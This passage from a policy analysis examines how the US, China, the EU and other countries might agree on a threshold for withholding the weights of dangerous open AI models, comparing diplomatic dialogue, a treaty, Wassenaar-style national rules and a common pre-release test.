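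Waiting is also convenient for both sides. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. That gives the United States a reason to wait until China holds back, while China waits for a warning from the United States.

In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published by Transpacifica in July, Webster suggested two signs that Beijing had begun to impose limits. One was a developer keeping its best model closed after publishing earlier ones, and the other was an open model with government-required restrictions. Both have since appeared in part. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Alibaba had commercial reasons, and there is no public evidence that officials ordered either decision.

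### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

TAG24 reports that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that little further cooperation on AI followed. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to prevent "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. Taken literally, this aim would rule out publishing the weights of such models, because anyone could download them. According to The Wire China, American media had listed the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors as one of three AI topics for the summit, though officials did not confirm this.

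Public accounts of later talks do not seem to mention the subject. Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called this their first AI dialogue, although officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI.

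The incident channel would be most useful for accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into another country's computers, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A message sent after an accident would come too late to keep the model's weights private. But Triolo also says that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An agreement on when to withhold weights would need similar reporting rules and a shared threshold. If companies also had to report alarming results from tests of unreleased models, the governments could use the channel to warn each other before the weights were released.

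On 10 November, Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he instead described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

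In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. None of these reports mentions an agreement on open weights. Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but his answer was for American developers to stay ahead. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

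Loke and Casper's proposal in The Wire China would fit within the two governments' existing dialogue. They suggest a working group of policy and technical experts from both countries, advised by leading domestic developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If that went well, the group could draft common standards for high-risk open models, and later red lines for both open and closed models. They see no need to begin with a treaty. The group could not order anyone to withhold a model, but it would give developers' engineers an official place to talk, and neither government would have to concede much to set it up.

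### Where Europe and other countries fit in

The EU is not part of these talks, but a threshold that excluded it would let Mistral publish models that American and Chinese developers had to withhold. Unlike the US and China, the EU has binding safety duties for the models trained with the most compute. If the European Commission accepted the results of a common test as evidence that a developer had met those duties, developers with European customers would have a reason to take the test. That might influence Google or Alibaba more than any diplomatic statement, but it would have little effect on a start-up that sells nothing in Europe.

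Many other countries depend on Chinese open models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and has proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He also warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices". If Beijing then agreed with Washington to withhold the weights of the best models, those countries could accuse it of creating such an injustice itself.

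They would have practical objections too. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. A country that runs downloaded weights on its own machines does not face that risk.

One compromise would be to give each government a private copy of any model above the threshold, but this would be risky. If 50 governments each had a 1% chance of leaking their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A safer option would be for developers to host the models in several regions under contracts that guaranteed access, and to keep publishing weaker models.

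Poorer countries also stand to gain from a threshold, because a pandemic would spread across borders and do the most harm where hospitals are weakest. They might accept a threshold limited to biological weapons if they had some part in setting it, but a deal between only the US and China would exclude them.

### A treaty

A treaty could define the threshold, require governments to enforce it, and survive a change of leaders. The first step, persuading Washington to negotiate, is the most likely to fail. Trump explicitly opposes international regulation, and even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks any arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA reports that Chris McGuire,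 a former US security official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Separate national thresholds that match

Governments could instead adopt the same threshold in their own laws, each for its own reasons. China could require a test before it grants the automatic export licence it promises for open-source models. The EU could treat a failed test as an unacceptable risk under the AI Act. The United States would probably need a new law.

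Rival states have matched their controls like this before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. That system ended in 1994, and two years later 33 countries, including the United States and Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, now 42, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses. Each then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

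The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls is not a treaty, and no member can veto another's sale. But members tell one another when they refuse to export certain items. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years, it has to tell the rest, so countries can't undercut one another secretly. Something similar could work for models, with each government telling the others when it blocked a release and why.

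A release threshold would have to treat publication differently from Wassenaar. Wassenaar's lists exclude technology and software that are already in the public domain, so a company can escape many of the controls by giving its product away. A release threshold would have to control publication itself. Mistakes would also be harder to contain. If one Wassenaar member approves a bad sale, one buyer gets the goods and the other members can still refuse the next buyer, but once one government lets a developer publish a dangerous model, anyone can get it, whatever the other governments decide.

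Wassenaar has also been slow. In 2013 its members agreed to control certain hacking tools. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers complained that it would restrict ordinary defensive work, and the government withdrew it. Members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the agreement. By comparison, Chinese AI developers trail American ones by months. China has met with Wassenaar members and could copy their lists, but it does not belong to the arrangement, so the example shows rivalry between Washington and Moscow more than between Washington and Beijing.

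For open weights, passing the American law is the step most likely to fail. Congress would have to give officials power over open releases, which the administration promotes, and opponents would mainly argue that China might not do the same.

### A common test that governments endorse

Developers could also begin with a test of their own and ask governments to support it. The American members of the Frontier Model Forum already share a rough definition of biological danger, and DeepSeek now says it will test its stronger models without guardrails before it publishes them. These developers could try to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that counts as failure. Each government would then run the test with its own testers, recognise the other governments' results, and protect the developers from claims under competition law.

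This route could start sooner than the other two because its first steps need no legislation and little diplomacy. It is most likely to break down later, when a popular model fails the test. The developer would then have to give up customers over a result that was not legally binding, perhaps while a competitor sold something similar. Official endorsement would help only if it made breaking the promise worse for the developer than keeping it, and government praise for the test would not be enough to do that.

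A short national law could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that failed the test. It would be easier to pass once developers had used the test, because legislators would not have to define the danger themselves. China could probably act first, because its commerce ministry could simply make passing the test a condition of the export licence.
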